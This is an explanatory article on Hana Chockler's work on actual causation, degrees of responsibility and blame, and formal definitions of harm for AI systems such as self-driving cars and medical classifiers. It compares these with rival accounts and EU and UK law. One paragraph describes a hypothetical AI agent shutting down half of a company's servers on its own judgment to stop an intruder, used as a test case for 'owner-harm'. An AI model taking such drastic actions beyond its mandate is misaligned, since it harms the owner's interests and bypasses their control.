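# Hana Chockler on causes, harm and explanation in AI systems

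## Chockler's work and the theory of causation behind it

Hana Chockler is a professor of computer science at King's College London who works on causal reasoning. She applies to computer systems a formal theory of what it means for one event to cause another, developed mainly by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Two lines of her work concern AI directly. With Halpern and Sander Beckers, a researcher now at University College London, she defined what it means for an event or a machine's action to harm someone. With other colleagues, she built ReX, a tool that finds which parts of an input were enough to produce a classifier's output. Both lines of work use the same few definitions.

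### From checking programs to explaining them

Chockler began in formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical methods to prove that a program or chip design meets its specification. A common tool, the model checker, checks a design against a specification. If the design can violate the specification, the engineer gets a counterexample, a concrete run in which the violation occurs. Otherwise, the engineer gets only a message that no errors were found.

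A design can satisfy a specification trivially. For example, "every request receives a reply" holds in a design that never sends a request. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) relays the experience of a team at IBM that typically 20% of specifications passed trivially during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or its environment.

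In her doctorate, Chockler asked how anyone could be sure that the verification itself checked what people wanted, according to *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy* (Chen, 2024), an article based on an interview with her. She told Chen that, in hindsight, this was already a question about explanation: "How do we explain no errors found?" While working on it, she heard a talk by Halpern, a Cornell professor, and recognised her own problem in his. Halpern died in February 2026, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026).

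Verification engineers already had a test for whether part of a design matters to a positive result. They changed that part and checked whether the specification then failed. This test misses some parts that matter. Suppose a design answers one request with three grants in a row, and the specification is that every request eventually gets a grant. The specification still holds if you delete any one grant, so by this test none of the three matters, although together they are the only reason it holds. Halpern and Pearl had built their theory to handle cases like this.

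In 2002, Chockler wrote a paper with Halpern and her supervisor, Orna Kupferman, that recast such checks in terms of causes and measured how much each part contributes. Hardly anyone was interested. "No community understood what we were talking about," she told Chen; people wanted to know why she was bringing in philosophy. But the idea did reach industry, and by 2016 IBM's verification platform RuleBase included a tool that computes approximate causes of a failure and marks them as red dots on the trace shown to the engineer.

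Chockler worked at IBM Research before she joined King's in 2013, according to the biography for her 2022 seminar at Edinburgh, *Causality for Explanations and Other Applications*. From 2020 she was also a principal scientist at causaLens, a start-up that applies causal reasoning in many fields. She came to lead a research team there, as causaLens announced, but has since left the company. Her current large project is ReX, according to King's College London's *Professor Hana Chockler*, and she leads the London part of the CHAI (Causality in Healthcare AI) Hub. The hub is a publicly funded network across six British universities that aims to develop explainable causal AI for prevention, diagnosis and treatment.

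Chockler told Chen that she is interested in whatever people can build, verify and prove. In 2024 one of her team's next big goals was to extend its methods to large language models, where covering up a single "no" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph, but she said they were "not there yet."

She has also made a case for her methods to regulators. In 2020 she led King's College London's part in a British research project on governing autonomous systems. She said in the university's *King's expertise in causal reasoning furthering research in Trusted Autonomous Systems* (2020) that "measurable and computable responsibility" would give governance decisions a better basis and let regulators predict the effect of changes. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives another reason for formal definitions: autonomous systems lack the informal understanding of harm that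 guides human agents. That is less obviously true of a language model than of the cars, drones and scan classifiers in the paper's examples, but a court would need an explicit standard either way.

### Causal models and the but-for test

A causal model is a set of variables together with equations for how each depends on the others. For example, a model of why a walker came home soaked could use three variables. R is 1 if it rained, C is 1 if a car drove through a puddle and splashed the walker, and W is 1 if the walker is wet. Each is otherwise 0. The equation W = max(R, C) means that either source of water is enough to make the walker wet. Factors outside the model, such as the weather system and the driver's route, determine R and C, and the values of these factors are called the context. As long as no variable depends on itself through a loop, the context determines the value of every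 variable, in this case first R and C, then W.

The equations run in one direction. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, one intervenes on it by replacing its equation with the new value, leaving every other equation alone, and solving again. Setting R to 0 can change W, because R appears in the equation for W, but setting W to 0, for example by giving the walker a raincoat, does not change the weather.

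Under the oldest test for causation, an event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The idea goes back at least to David Hume, and it is the standard test in law. On a day with rain and no car, setting R to 0 changes W to 0, so the rain is a but-for cause of the soaking.

In Chen's article, the car comes by as well, so R and C are both 1. If R were 0, C would still be 1, and so would W. If C were 0 instead, the rain would still soak the walker. By the but-for test, neither the rain nor the car made the walker wet, so the wetness has no cause.

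### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl's first answer, in 2001, was to apply the but-for test in an altered situation, which they called a contingency. If the car had stayed away, the walker would be wet if it rained and dry if it didn't, so the rain is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the splash.

The freedom to alter the situation also causes problems. In the stock example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not. But if one may imagine that Suzy never threw, Billy's throw becomes decisive too. Halpern and Pearl blocked that verdict by adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle and a clause restricting which changes to the situation are allowed. Hopkins and Pearl published a counterexample in 2003, and Halpern and Pearl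 tightened the clause in 2005 to deal with it. Other researchers then found more counterexamples. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) removed the freedom to change the other variables when applying the but-for test and allowed only holding some of them at their actual values.

Under this modified definition, an event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a given model and context, if three conditions hold:

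- **AC1.** X = x and φ both really happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables (possibly empty) and an alternative value x′ such that, if one sets X to x′ while holding the variables in W at their actual values w, φ no longer holds. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, where M is the model and u the context.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the main condition. When W is empty, it is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

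In the bottle example, Suzy's rock hits whenever she throws, and Billy's rock hits if he throws and hers doesn't hit. In reality, Billy's rock did not hit. If we freeze that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw passes AC2. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle breaks whichever variables we freeze, because Suzy's rock still hits it. The frozen scenario is odd, since Suzy doesn't throw and Billy misses despite his perfect aim. But it matches the reason people give for calling Suzy the culprit, which is that her rock was the one that hit.

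In the walker's case, by contrast, the rain alone fails AC2, because the walker is still wet if we take away the rain and hold the splash at its actual value. The splash alone fails for the same reason. The pair passes AC2, because the walker is dry when both R and C are set to 0. It also satisfies AC3, because neither passes by itself. So the rain and the splash together are the cause, and each is part of it. Chen, who follows the original definition, calls each one a cause. Halpern gives the same analysis for a forest that either a dropped match or a lightning strike would have burned down. He also proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition was already a cause under the two earlier versions.

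The converse fails, and the cases where it fails are the best argument for the change. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man never fires, and a third man shoots the prisoner with his own gun. Under the original definition, loading the unused gun was a cause of the death, because one could imagine the second man firing and the third holding back. A stranger case is an election in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. B's voters are not causes of A's victory under any of the definitions, but if the ballot also has a third candidate who gets no votes, they become causes under both older versions. This is because one can now imagine eight of A's supporters switching to the third candidate, and a single B voter who joined them would then produce a tie. Under the modified definition, neither loading the unused gun nor voting for B is a cause.

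What counts as a cause depends on the model under every version of the definition. The model of the walker's story could, for example, include separate variables for being soaked by rain alone, by the car alone, and by both. If "by the car alone" is then held at its actual value, 0, and the rain is removed, none of the three routes is active, the walker stays dry, and the rain counts as a cause in its own right. Halpern regards this as a feature, since someone who includes such variables evidently cares how the walker got soaked. That seems fair, but it also means that two parties to a dispute can each use a defensible model and identify different causes. Halpern does not claim to have found the right definition. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue for one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

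### Degree of responsibility

The definition so far classifies an event only as a cause or not a cause. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern added degrees of responsibility. An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to other variables needed to make the event a but-for cause. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

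Their example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters is decisive, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If he wins 11–0, one voter's choice matters only after five of the others have switched sides, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. At 1001–0, the degree would be 1/501. For the walker, removing the car makes the rain decisive, so the rain has degree 1/2. If ten cars had gone past, it would have degree 1/11. In the design with three grants, each grant has degree 1/3, although the older test identified none of them as a cause. An engineer can read the degree as a measure of fault tolerance. A component with degree 1 is a single point of failure, while a degree of 1/3 means that the result survives the loss of any two components.

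Chockler and Halpern based this measure on the original definition, which permits such changes. In simple cases the modified definition gives the same number. The causes of an 11–0 win are then groups of six voters, because six have to switch together to change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In other cases the number depends on how the problem is set up. Suzy's degree of responsibility for the bottle breaking is 1 if the setup allows the odd scenario in which Billy's accurate throw misses, and 1/2 if it doesn't.

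Exact answers also take a lot of computation. Chockler writes that the full computation is intractable for all but very small systems, but that searching only for causes above some threshold of responsibility makes it manageable for real ones. Deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, which is still hard in general but one complexity level easier than under the original. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts. Khen Elimelech's group at King's College London uses a search guided by responsibility to work out which events led a self-driving car to crash, with orders of magnitude less computation than a baseline method, according to the university's *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026).

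The formula captures less than the word "responsibility" suggests, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The only voter in a 1–0 election and one of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election both score 1. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses only under both loads, the two people also score the same, unless one adds weights to the variables, as the paper suggests.

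The formula also leaves out what the agent knew. The paper therefore defines a second quantity, the degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which, the man with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. Neither number is enough to settle a moral question. The two write that Truman was in part responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Judging whether he acted wrongly would also require considering what else he could have done and what would have happened as a result, and their definitions deliberately leave out alternative actions.

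## When an AI system's action counts as harm

Deciding whether an event harmed someone means comparing what happened with a baseline, and philosophers disagree about which baseline to use. On the standard view, the counterfactual comparative account, the baseline is what would have happened without the event. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives the usual wording: an event is harmful overall for a person if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur.

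The philosopher Ben Bradley gave up on this account in 2012. He thought its counterexamples looked fatal, and no rival had caught on. He called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. His two main concerns were the problems that de Villiers-Botha (2017), in *Harm*, calls omission and pre-emption. The first is that the account counts every failure to do someone a favour as a harm. The second is that it implies that there is no harm when another misfortune was about to do the same damage anyway.

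Beckers and colleagues think the notion of harm is worth keeping. In their 2022 paper and its longer 2024 version, they argue that pre-emption is an old problem about causation, which the definition of actual causation already solves. Handling omission also requires a default level of well-being.

### The three conditions

The nearest earlier account is by Thomas Bontly, who proposed in 2016 that an event harms a person if the event, rather than some alternative event, causes one state of affairs rather than another, and the person is worse off in the state that came about. Northcott had made a similar proposal in *Harm and Causation* (2015).

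Beckers and colleagues replace the states of affairs with a single outcome variable, O. Each possible outcome o has a utility U(o) between 0 and 1, usually according to the preferences of the person at risk. The model also includes a default utility, d. An event X = x with outcome o harms the person, in a model M and context u, if there is an alternative x′ for which two conditions hold:

- **H1.** The actual outcome is worse than the default: U(o) < d.
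- **H2.** X = x rather than X = x′ causes o rather than some better outcome o′, so that U(o) < U(o′).

The harm is strict if the same alternative also meets a third condition:

- **H3.** The actual outcome is no better than the outcome o″ that would have followed from the alternative: U(o) ≤ U(o″), where (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′](O = o″).

H2 is Bontly's account with "causes" formally defined as actual causation, so the better outcome o′ may come from a scenario in which some other variables stay fixed at their real values. The outcome o″ in H3 comes from the plain but-for scenario, with no other variables fixed.

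H1 and H3 are additions to Bontly's account. H1 addresses the omission problem, since not receiving a favour usually leaves a person no worse off than the default. H3 covers cases where the alternative would have been even worse. The authors expect harm and strict harm to differ only rarely, because that requires at least three possible outcomes, with the actual one better than o″ and worse than o′.

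The comparison in H2 is needed because, without it, any event that causes an outcome below the default would count as harm. A successful operation that could only ever bring temporary relief would then harm the patient, because the default is to be alive and healthy. The authors also discuss Barney, a man with a painful disease. He takes pill A on Monday, and would take pill B on Tuesday only if he had skipped pill A. The two pills together would cure him, pill A alone cures him partly, and without pill A nothing helps. Barney ends up partly cured, which is below the default, and pill A caused that outcome. But skipping pill A would only have left him worse, whichever facts one freezes, so H2 fails and taking the pill did not harm him. By the same conditions, skipping pill B did harm him.

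### Cannonballs and golf clubs

Bradley's example of pre-emption is about Batman, who drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body, and it would have killed him if he had still been alive. Let H be 1 if he has a heart attack and C be 1 if the cannonball hits him. S is 1 if he dies of the heart attack, K is 1 if the cannonball kills him, and D is 1 if he is dead. The equations are:

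- S = H
- K = C ∧ ¬S (the cannonball kills him if it hits him and his heart is still beating)
- D = S ∨ K (he is dead if either one kills him)

In the actual case, H, C, S and D are 1 and K is 0. Without the heart attack, S becomes 0, K becomes 1, and Batman still dies, so on the standard account the heart attack did not harm him. But if we hold K at its actual value of 0 and set H to 0, nothing kills him and D is 0. So H2 holds, and with being alive as the default, H1 holds too. H3 also holds, because he would have died either way and H3 allows a tie. The heart attack therefore strictly harmed him, as most people would say.

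The same analysis applies to a military drone in the paper's introduction. The drone has to decide whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps, but it cannot tell them apart. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees. It harms them, even though they would have died anyway.

In the standard example of omission, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. The standard account counts this as harm because Robin would have been better off with the clubs. H2 holds for the same reason, but H1 fails. Nothing in the story entitles Robin to golf clubs, so the default is the utility of not having them, and Robin's utility equals that default. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs at the start of every season, the default would plausibly be higher, and keeping the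 clubs would then count as harm.

Tipping works the same way. A waiter in the United States depends on tips and nearly always gets one, so the authors set the default at receiving a tip, and a customer who leaves nothing harms him. Where nobody expects a tip, as in parts of Europe, leaving nothing does not harm the waiter. The equations and utilities are the same in both places, and only the default, d, differs. The authors give no general recipe for choosing it.

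### The car and the fence

In the main AI example, a standard requires a self-driving car to give its driver ten seconds to take over. A car comes upon a stationary vehicle on a highway and will hit it in eight seconds. Because that is too little time under the standard, the system doesn't alert the driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, his injury would have been much worse. Bob says that the car harmed him, and that with a warning he could have swerved around the vehicle and come away unhurt.

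Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary vehicle, and the default utility is 1. In the manufacturer's model, the system either steers into the fence (F = 1) or does nothing (F = 0). The variable C is 1 if there is a stationary vehicle ahead, FH is 1 if the car hits the fence, and CH is 1 if it hits the vehicle. The equations are F = C, FH = F and CH = C ∧ ¬FH, the last because hitting the fence prevents the other collision. In the actual case, C, F and FH are 1, CH is 0, and Bob's utility is 0.5.

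H1 holds because Bob's utility of 0.5 is less than 1. H2 also holds. If CH is held at its actual value of 0 and F is set to 0, the car hits nothing and Bob's utility is 1, so steering into the fence rather than doing nothing caused him to be hurt rather than unhurt. H3 fails because, if F is set to 0 and no variable is held fixed, the car hits the stationary vehicle and Bob's utility is 0, which is less than 0.5. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified because the alternative was worse.

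Bob's model includes a third option, F = 2, in which the car alerts him. If he is right about his driving, an alert would have given him a utility of 1. H1 and H2 hold as before, and H3 now holds too, because 0.5 is less than 1. Only one alternative has to meet all three conditions, so the car strictly harmed him.

The definition doesn't settle which model is right, but it shows that the dispute is about whether a warning was a real option. A court can hear evidence on that. The verdict of harm in the two-option model is more contentious. The philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg considered a case with essentially the same structure and saw no harm in it. To find harm there, one has to imagine a car that neither turns aside nor hits the vehicle straight ahead.

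### Two objections

A talk by Jonathan Richens first prompted Chockler and her co-authors to look closely at harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) developed a rival definition, which compares the real action with a default action. They also argued that the definition by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern counts some harmless cases as harm.

Richens and colleagues describe a case in which a soldier is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Richens and colleagues think it is wrong to say that the officer's decision harmed the soldier, since he would have died whatever the officer did.

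Let R be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, and let S₁ and S₂ be 1 if the first and second sharpshooters shoot, respectively. The first shoots if there is a rescue attempt (S₁ = R), and the second shoots if there isn't (S₂ = ¬R). The soldier lives only if R is 1 and nobody shoots. In reality, R and S₁ are 0. If S₁ is held at 0 and R is set to 1, neither sharpshooter shoots and the soldier lives, so H2 holds. H1 holds if the default is that the soldier is alive.

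H3 is satisfied even though a rescue attempt would not have helped the soldier, because it requires only that the alternative be no worse. With R set to 1 and nothing frozen, the soldier still dies, so the two utilities are equal and the verdict is strict harm. Changing ≤ to < in H3 would change the verdict from strict harm to harm, both here and in the case of Batman's heart attack.

The equations Richens and colleagues use in this objection have a flaw. In them, the soldier dies whenever R is 0, whether or not anyone shoots, so the fatal shot isn't a cause of his death either. Adding a variable for death by drowning fixes this, as the Batman model does with a variable for death by cannonball. The shot then counts as harm, but so does the officer's decision, so the objection still holds.

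Beckers and colleagues answer with a simpler case. An officer has two soldiers, one of whom is a spy who does the opposite of what the officer orders, so one of them will shoot the victim either way. If the officer gives the order to shoot, it sounds right to say he caused the death. If he withholds it, that sounds much less plausible, although the causal structure is the same. They say one could appeal to the moral difference between giving the order and withholding it, but they regard the puzzle as an unsolved problem about causation in general and set it aside.

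This is a problem about causation in general, but a definition of harm that relies on actual causation also has it. The pattern is common for machines too. If a self-driving car must choose between two lanes with an obstacle in each, and the passenger would suffer the same injury in either, then by the same reasoning either choice strictly harms the passenger. The authors seem to accept such verdicts. They say that someone forced to choose which of two children will live suffers strict harm from the choice, even though the other choice was exactly as bad.

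In the second objection, Batman again keeps the golf clubs. Without his knowledge, Eve is planning to rob Robin, which she wouldn't dare do if Robin were holding a club. She robs him. The natural default is for Robin to have no clubs and keep his money. The robbery leaves him worse off than this default, which wouldn't have happened if Batman had given him the clubs, so under the definition Batman's decision strictly harmed him. Richens and colleagues say that Batman merely failed to benefit Robin, as in the original story. Lowering the default doesn't solve the problem, because any default low enough to imply that Batman did no harm would imply the same of Eve.

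Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman's decision harmed Robin, but they distinguish causing Robin to go without golf clubs from causing someone to rob him. They regard harm as morally neutral. Forest fires, for example, cause harm, but nobody blames them. Saying that Batman's decision harmed Robin therefore doesn't imply that Batman did anything wrong. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame gives the desired result here, since it is close to zero for someone who had no reason to expect a robbery.

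This reply works better than the one about the soldiers. Batman's decision did make a difference to Robin, and the verdict may well sound wrong because it suggests blame. The officer's decision made no difference to whether the soldier lived, so separating harm from blame doesn't help much there. The neutrality is also incomplete. Whether an American waiter or a long-serving caddy is harmed depends on what he is entitled to expect, and that judgment about norms enters through the default.

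### Who picks the default

The authors regard the open default as a feature. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life can express this as a disagreement about the default, d. The same applies when a hospital's scan classifier misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family points out that a human would probably have caught the tumour. The hospital answers that the system is more accurate than humans overall, and that the death should be compared only with outcomes that were possible under the policy of using it.

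But the modeler has considerable freedom. In another example, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast river. If a clean rescue was possible and the default is for Betty to be unhurt, Veronica harmed her. If the default is for Betty to drown, Veronica did not harm her, and the authors call that choice of default "quite defensible" given Betty's situation. The manufacturer could similarly argue that, because Bob was eight seconds from a serious crash, the default should not be that he comes away unhurt. With d at 0.5 or below, H1 fails and the car did not harm him. The same crash can therefore count as no harm, harm or strict harm, each under a model that a competent lawyer could defend.

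Beckers and colleagues object that a default action has little purpose if any action can serve as the default. The same is true of a default utility. They acknowledge that applying their definition requires guidelines for choosing the variables and the default, which they leave to others. Philosophers also dispute whether harm should depend on such choices. Alastair Norcross holds that whether an act counts as harm depends on the alternative one has in mind in the context. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him and argues that some acts are harmful without any such qualification.

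Once the list of options is fixed, the definition doesn't count an action as a strict harm if every alternative would have left the person worse off, whatever the default. If a regulator sets both the default and the options before any accident, the facts determine whether an action was a harm. When the parties set them afterwards, the definition mostly helps them state what they disagree about, which is useful but doesn't settle whether there was harm.

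Fixing the default by rule also has drawbacks. *Owner-Harm* (2026), which deals with AI agents that damage the interests of whoever deployed them, uses the state of the world before the agent acted as the baseline. An agent's actions cause owner-harm if the owner ends up with lower utility than before and one of the actions was a cause of the change. Suppose an agent shuts down half of a company's servers to stop an intruder from wiping all of them. This counts as owner-harm because the company is worse off than before and the shutdown was a cause. The definition has no counterpart to H3 that would distinguish this case from sabotage.

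### Harm in the law

Beckers and colleagues had legislation in mind. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act contained more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful", and the European Commission reported that stakeholders wanted a definition. The adopted Act's list of definitions, *Article 3*, has had 70 entries since the amendments of 2026, but none is for harm. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The EU's 2023 regulation on product safety does much the same, according to *Risk*, a glossary entry by the EU's railway agency.

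Article 3 also defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious harm to property or the environment, among other things. It doesn't define "leads to" either, so the choice of causal test could matter. If an error by a hospital's AI system kills a patient whom a second, independent error would have killed a minute later, the first error led to the death under actual causation but not under a but-for test. A morally neutral notion of harm also suits this category, because one can record an incident before deciding who was at fault.

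When EU lawmakers wanted to rule out a specific harm, they named the practice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, bans AI systems for generating sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban doesn't rely on a general test of harm. The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards for those systems are still in preparation. They could still define harm more exactly, though nothing indicates that they will.

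For Britain, the authors cite a 2022 recommendation by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland that the manufacturer, not the driver, should be responsible for a self-driving car's crashes. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely follows this approach. It protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and makes an authorised company responsible instead. Whether the car harmed Bob is a separate question. The Act also calls for safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is for self-driving cars in general, not for judging a single crash, but a court that wanted to apply H1 could get a default from it by asking how Bob would have fared with such a driver at the wheel.

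## Measuring harm and the dispute over the baseline

A yes-or-no judgment about harm is little help to a hospital or carmaker that wants the least harmful of several options. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern therefore extended their definition of harm to measure how much harm is done. They presented the paper at a conference in 2023, and an expanded version from 2026 also discusses a dispute in medicine.

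### From a verdict to an amount

Suppose that an action, rather than some alternative, causes outcome o rather than outcome o′. Relative to that alternative, the quantitative harm is

max(0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o))

The amount of harm is how far the utility of the actual outcome falls below the default utility d or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. If several alternatives qualify, the largest amount counts. The amount is positive exactly when the action harms the person under the earlier definition, leaving strict harm aside.

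Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100 and each dollar of tip gives the waiter a utility of 0.01. A 20% tip is customary, so d is 0.2. But Alice has only $5 in cash, and the restaurant takes only cash tips. If she leaves $1, the waiter gets 0.01 when he could have had 0.05, so the harm is 0.04. If she leaves all $5, she does no harm, although the tip is far below the customary amount. If she had $30, tipping all of it would maximise the waiter's utility, but any tip of $20 or more would do no harm.

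The authors replace d with an interval to account for benefit. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a present worth $15 to $20, a cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits the child, and one in that range does neither.

### Risk

When the outcome is uncertain, one can multiply the harm in each context by that context's probability and add up the results. Even this simple rule can disagree with expected utility. Suppose a patient can take medication (utility 0.5) or have surgery that cures with probability 1 − p (utility 1) and kills with probability p (utility 0). If p is below 0.5, surgery has the higher expected utility.

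With full health as the default, medication harms the patient only if surgery would have worked, so its expected harm is 0.5(1 − p). Surgery harms the patient only if it kills, and the harm is then 0.5 because medication would have achieved only 0.5. Its expected harm is 0.5p, so surgery is still preferred. (The paper gives 0.5 and p, which don't seem to follow from its formula, but the ranking is the same.) If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm, while surgery still has an expected harm of 0.5p. The authors see this as sensible caution when one option is good enough. But this default favours medication however small p is, because the measure doesn't count improvements above the default.

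Expected harm also fails to match some common preferences. In another example, a self-driving car has a fatal crash on one trip in a million at the speed limit, and on one in two million at 80% of the limit. A fast trip has utility 1, a slow one 0.9 and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 for driving fast and 0.1 for driving slowly. Yet most people in the example want the faster car, even after hearing the numbers. The authors therefore apply a weighting function to each probability before multiplying it by the harm. If the function turns one in two million into 0, the harm of driving fast drops to 0, below that of driving slowly.

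The authors apply the same idea to a puzzle by Norcross. People tend to judge one premature death worse than five million headaches. They judge the headaches worse than five million people each driving to buy a painkiller at a one-in-a-million risk of death. But they judge the same risk from a poisonous gas worse than the one death, which seems to make the ranking circular. The authors answer that people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, so they give the two risks different weights and the ranking is not circular.

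Even if people judge this way, a carmaker needs a reason to do the same. The authors cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's observation that many Americans drove instead of flying after the September 11 attacks, and that more people died as a result. They leave it to policymakers to balance how people do weigh risks against how they should. The formula also has a technical weakness, because the weights apply to single contexts. If a modeler splits a 1% risk into a million very rare contexts, a function that rounds tiny probabilities to zero counts the whole risk as zero.

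### Many people

The simplest way to measure harm to a population is to add up the harm to each person. Suppose a healthy man, Billy, walks past a hospital where five patients will die unless each gets a different organ. Maximising expected utility seems to favour killing Billy for his organs. The authors take the default to be that all six stay in their current state of health. Under this default, taking the organs harms Billy, and leaving him alone harms nobody.

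This works only if a patient's "current state" includes dying of the illness. If the default for the patients is to stay alive with a failing organ, leaving Billy alone harms all five of them, and killing him could cause less total harm.

The authors also treat the case with a penalty for singling people out. They say that a policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems much worse if all of them come from one poor minority than if they are chosen at random. The modeler therefore lists in advance the groups that need protection. If the average harm in one of these groups exceeds the population average by more than a margin β, the policy's total harm goes up by a penalty α. A group can consist of one person, so Billy can count as a group. If every available policy disproportionately harms some listed group, the policies are compared by their total harm without the penalty.

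### A default action instead of a default utility

Richens and colleagues measure harm against what would have happened under a default action. If a is the real action, y its outcome and ā the default action, the harm is

h = Σ P(Y would have been y* under ā, given a and y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y*. Benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. They prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between that action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit. To make an agent averse to harm, they have it maximise U − λh instead. One unit of harm then needs 1 + λ units of benefit to make up for it.

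In their example, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment, which would return $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return her $80, or make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10. If it maximises expected return, it multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. If it penalises variance, it never makes the clever trade, however strong the penalty, because the market's ordinary fluctuations also count against the trade. If it penalises harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default action, it makes the trade once the weight on harm, λ, is above about 12.

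Richens and colleagues also prove a result about objectives that depend only on the action and what actually happened, such as standard training objectives and ratings by human users. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that the objective favours needlessly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains. The theorem does not show how likely such a change is. They illustrate the problem with a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. In the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

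### Two treatments that save equally many

Both groups analyse a disease that kills half of untreated patients. In the model by Richens and colleagues, three independent traits decide what happens to a patient:

- With probability 0.5, the patient is robust and would survive without treatment.
- With probability 0.4, the patient is resistant to treatment 1, which then has no effect.
- With probability 0.2, the patient is allergic to treatment 2, which is then fatal. It cures everyone else.

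Under treatment 1, patients who are resistant and not robust die, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of patients. Treatment 2 kills the 20% who are allergic. Both treatments save 80%, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

If the default action is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies under it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms those who are both allergic and robust, or 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of patients.

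Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every other option, use actual causation, and take being cured as the default. Treatment 2 then harms everyone it kills, which is 20% of patients. Half of them would have died of the disease without treatment, but the disease did not kill them, and if one holds that fact fixed and removes the treatment, they live. Under treatment 1, 20% of patients also die. Treatment 2 would have saved those without the allergy, so treatment 1's harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. The other 4% would have died under any of the options.

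The same method gives 46% for leaving everyone untreated, because half of the patients die and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of those who die.

| Option | Survive | Harmed, default action "no treatment" | Harmed, default utility "cured" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

The 16% figure depends on a causal model that Beckers and colleagues don't write out. Suppose a patient dies under treatment 1 and is allergic to treatment 2, which would have cleared the disease and killed the patient only through the allergy. If one switches to treatment 2 while holding fixed that no allergic reaction occurred, the patient lives. Treatment 1 then harms the remaining 4% as well, by the same reasoning that made the officer's decision harm the drowning soldier. Both treatments now harm 20%, and the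 definition no longer explains why doctors prefer the first. To get 16%, one has to assume that treatment 2 does nothing against the disease in allergic patients.

### Which baseline?

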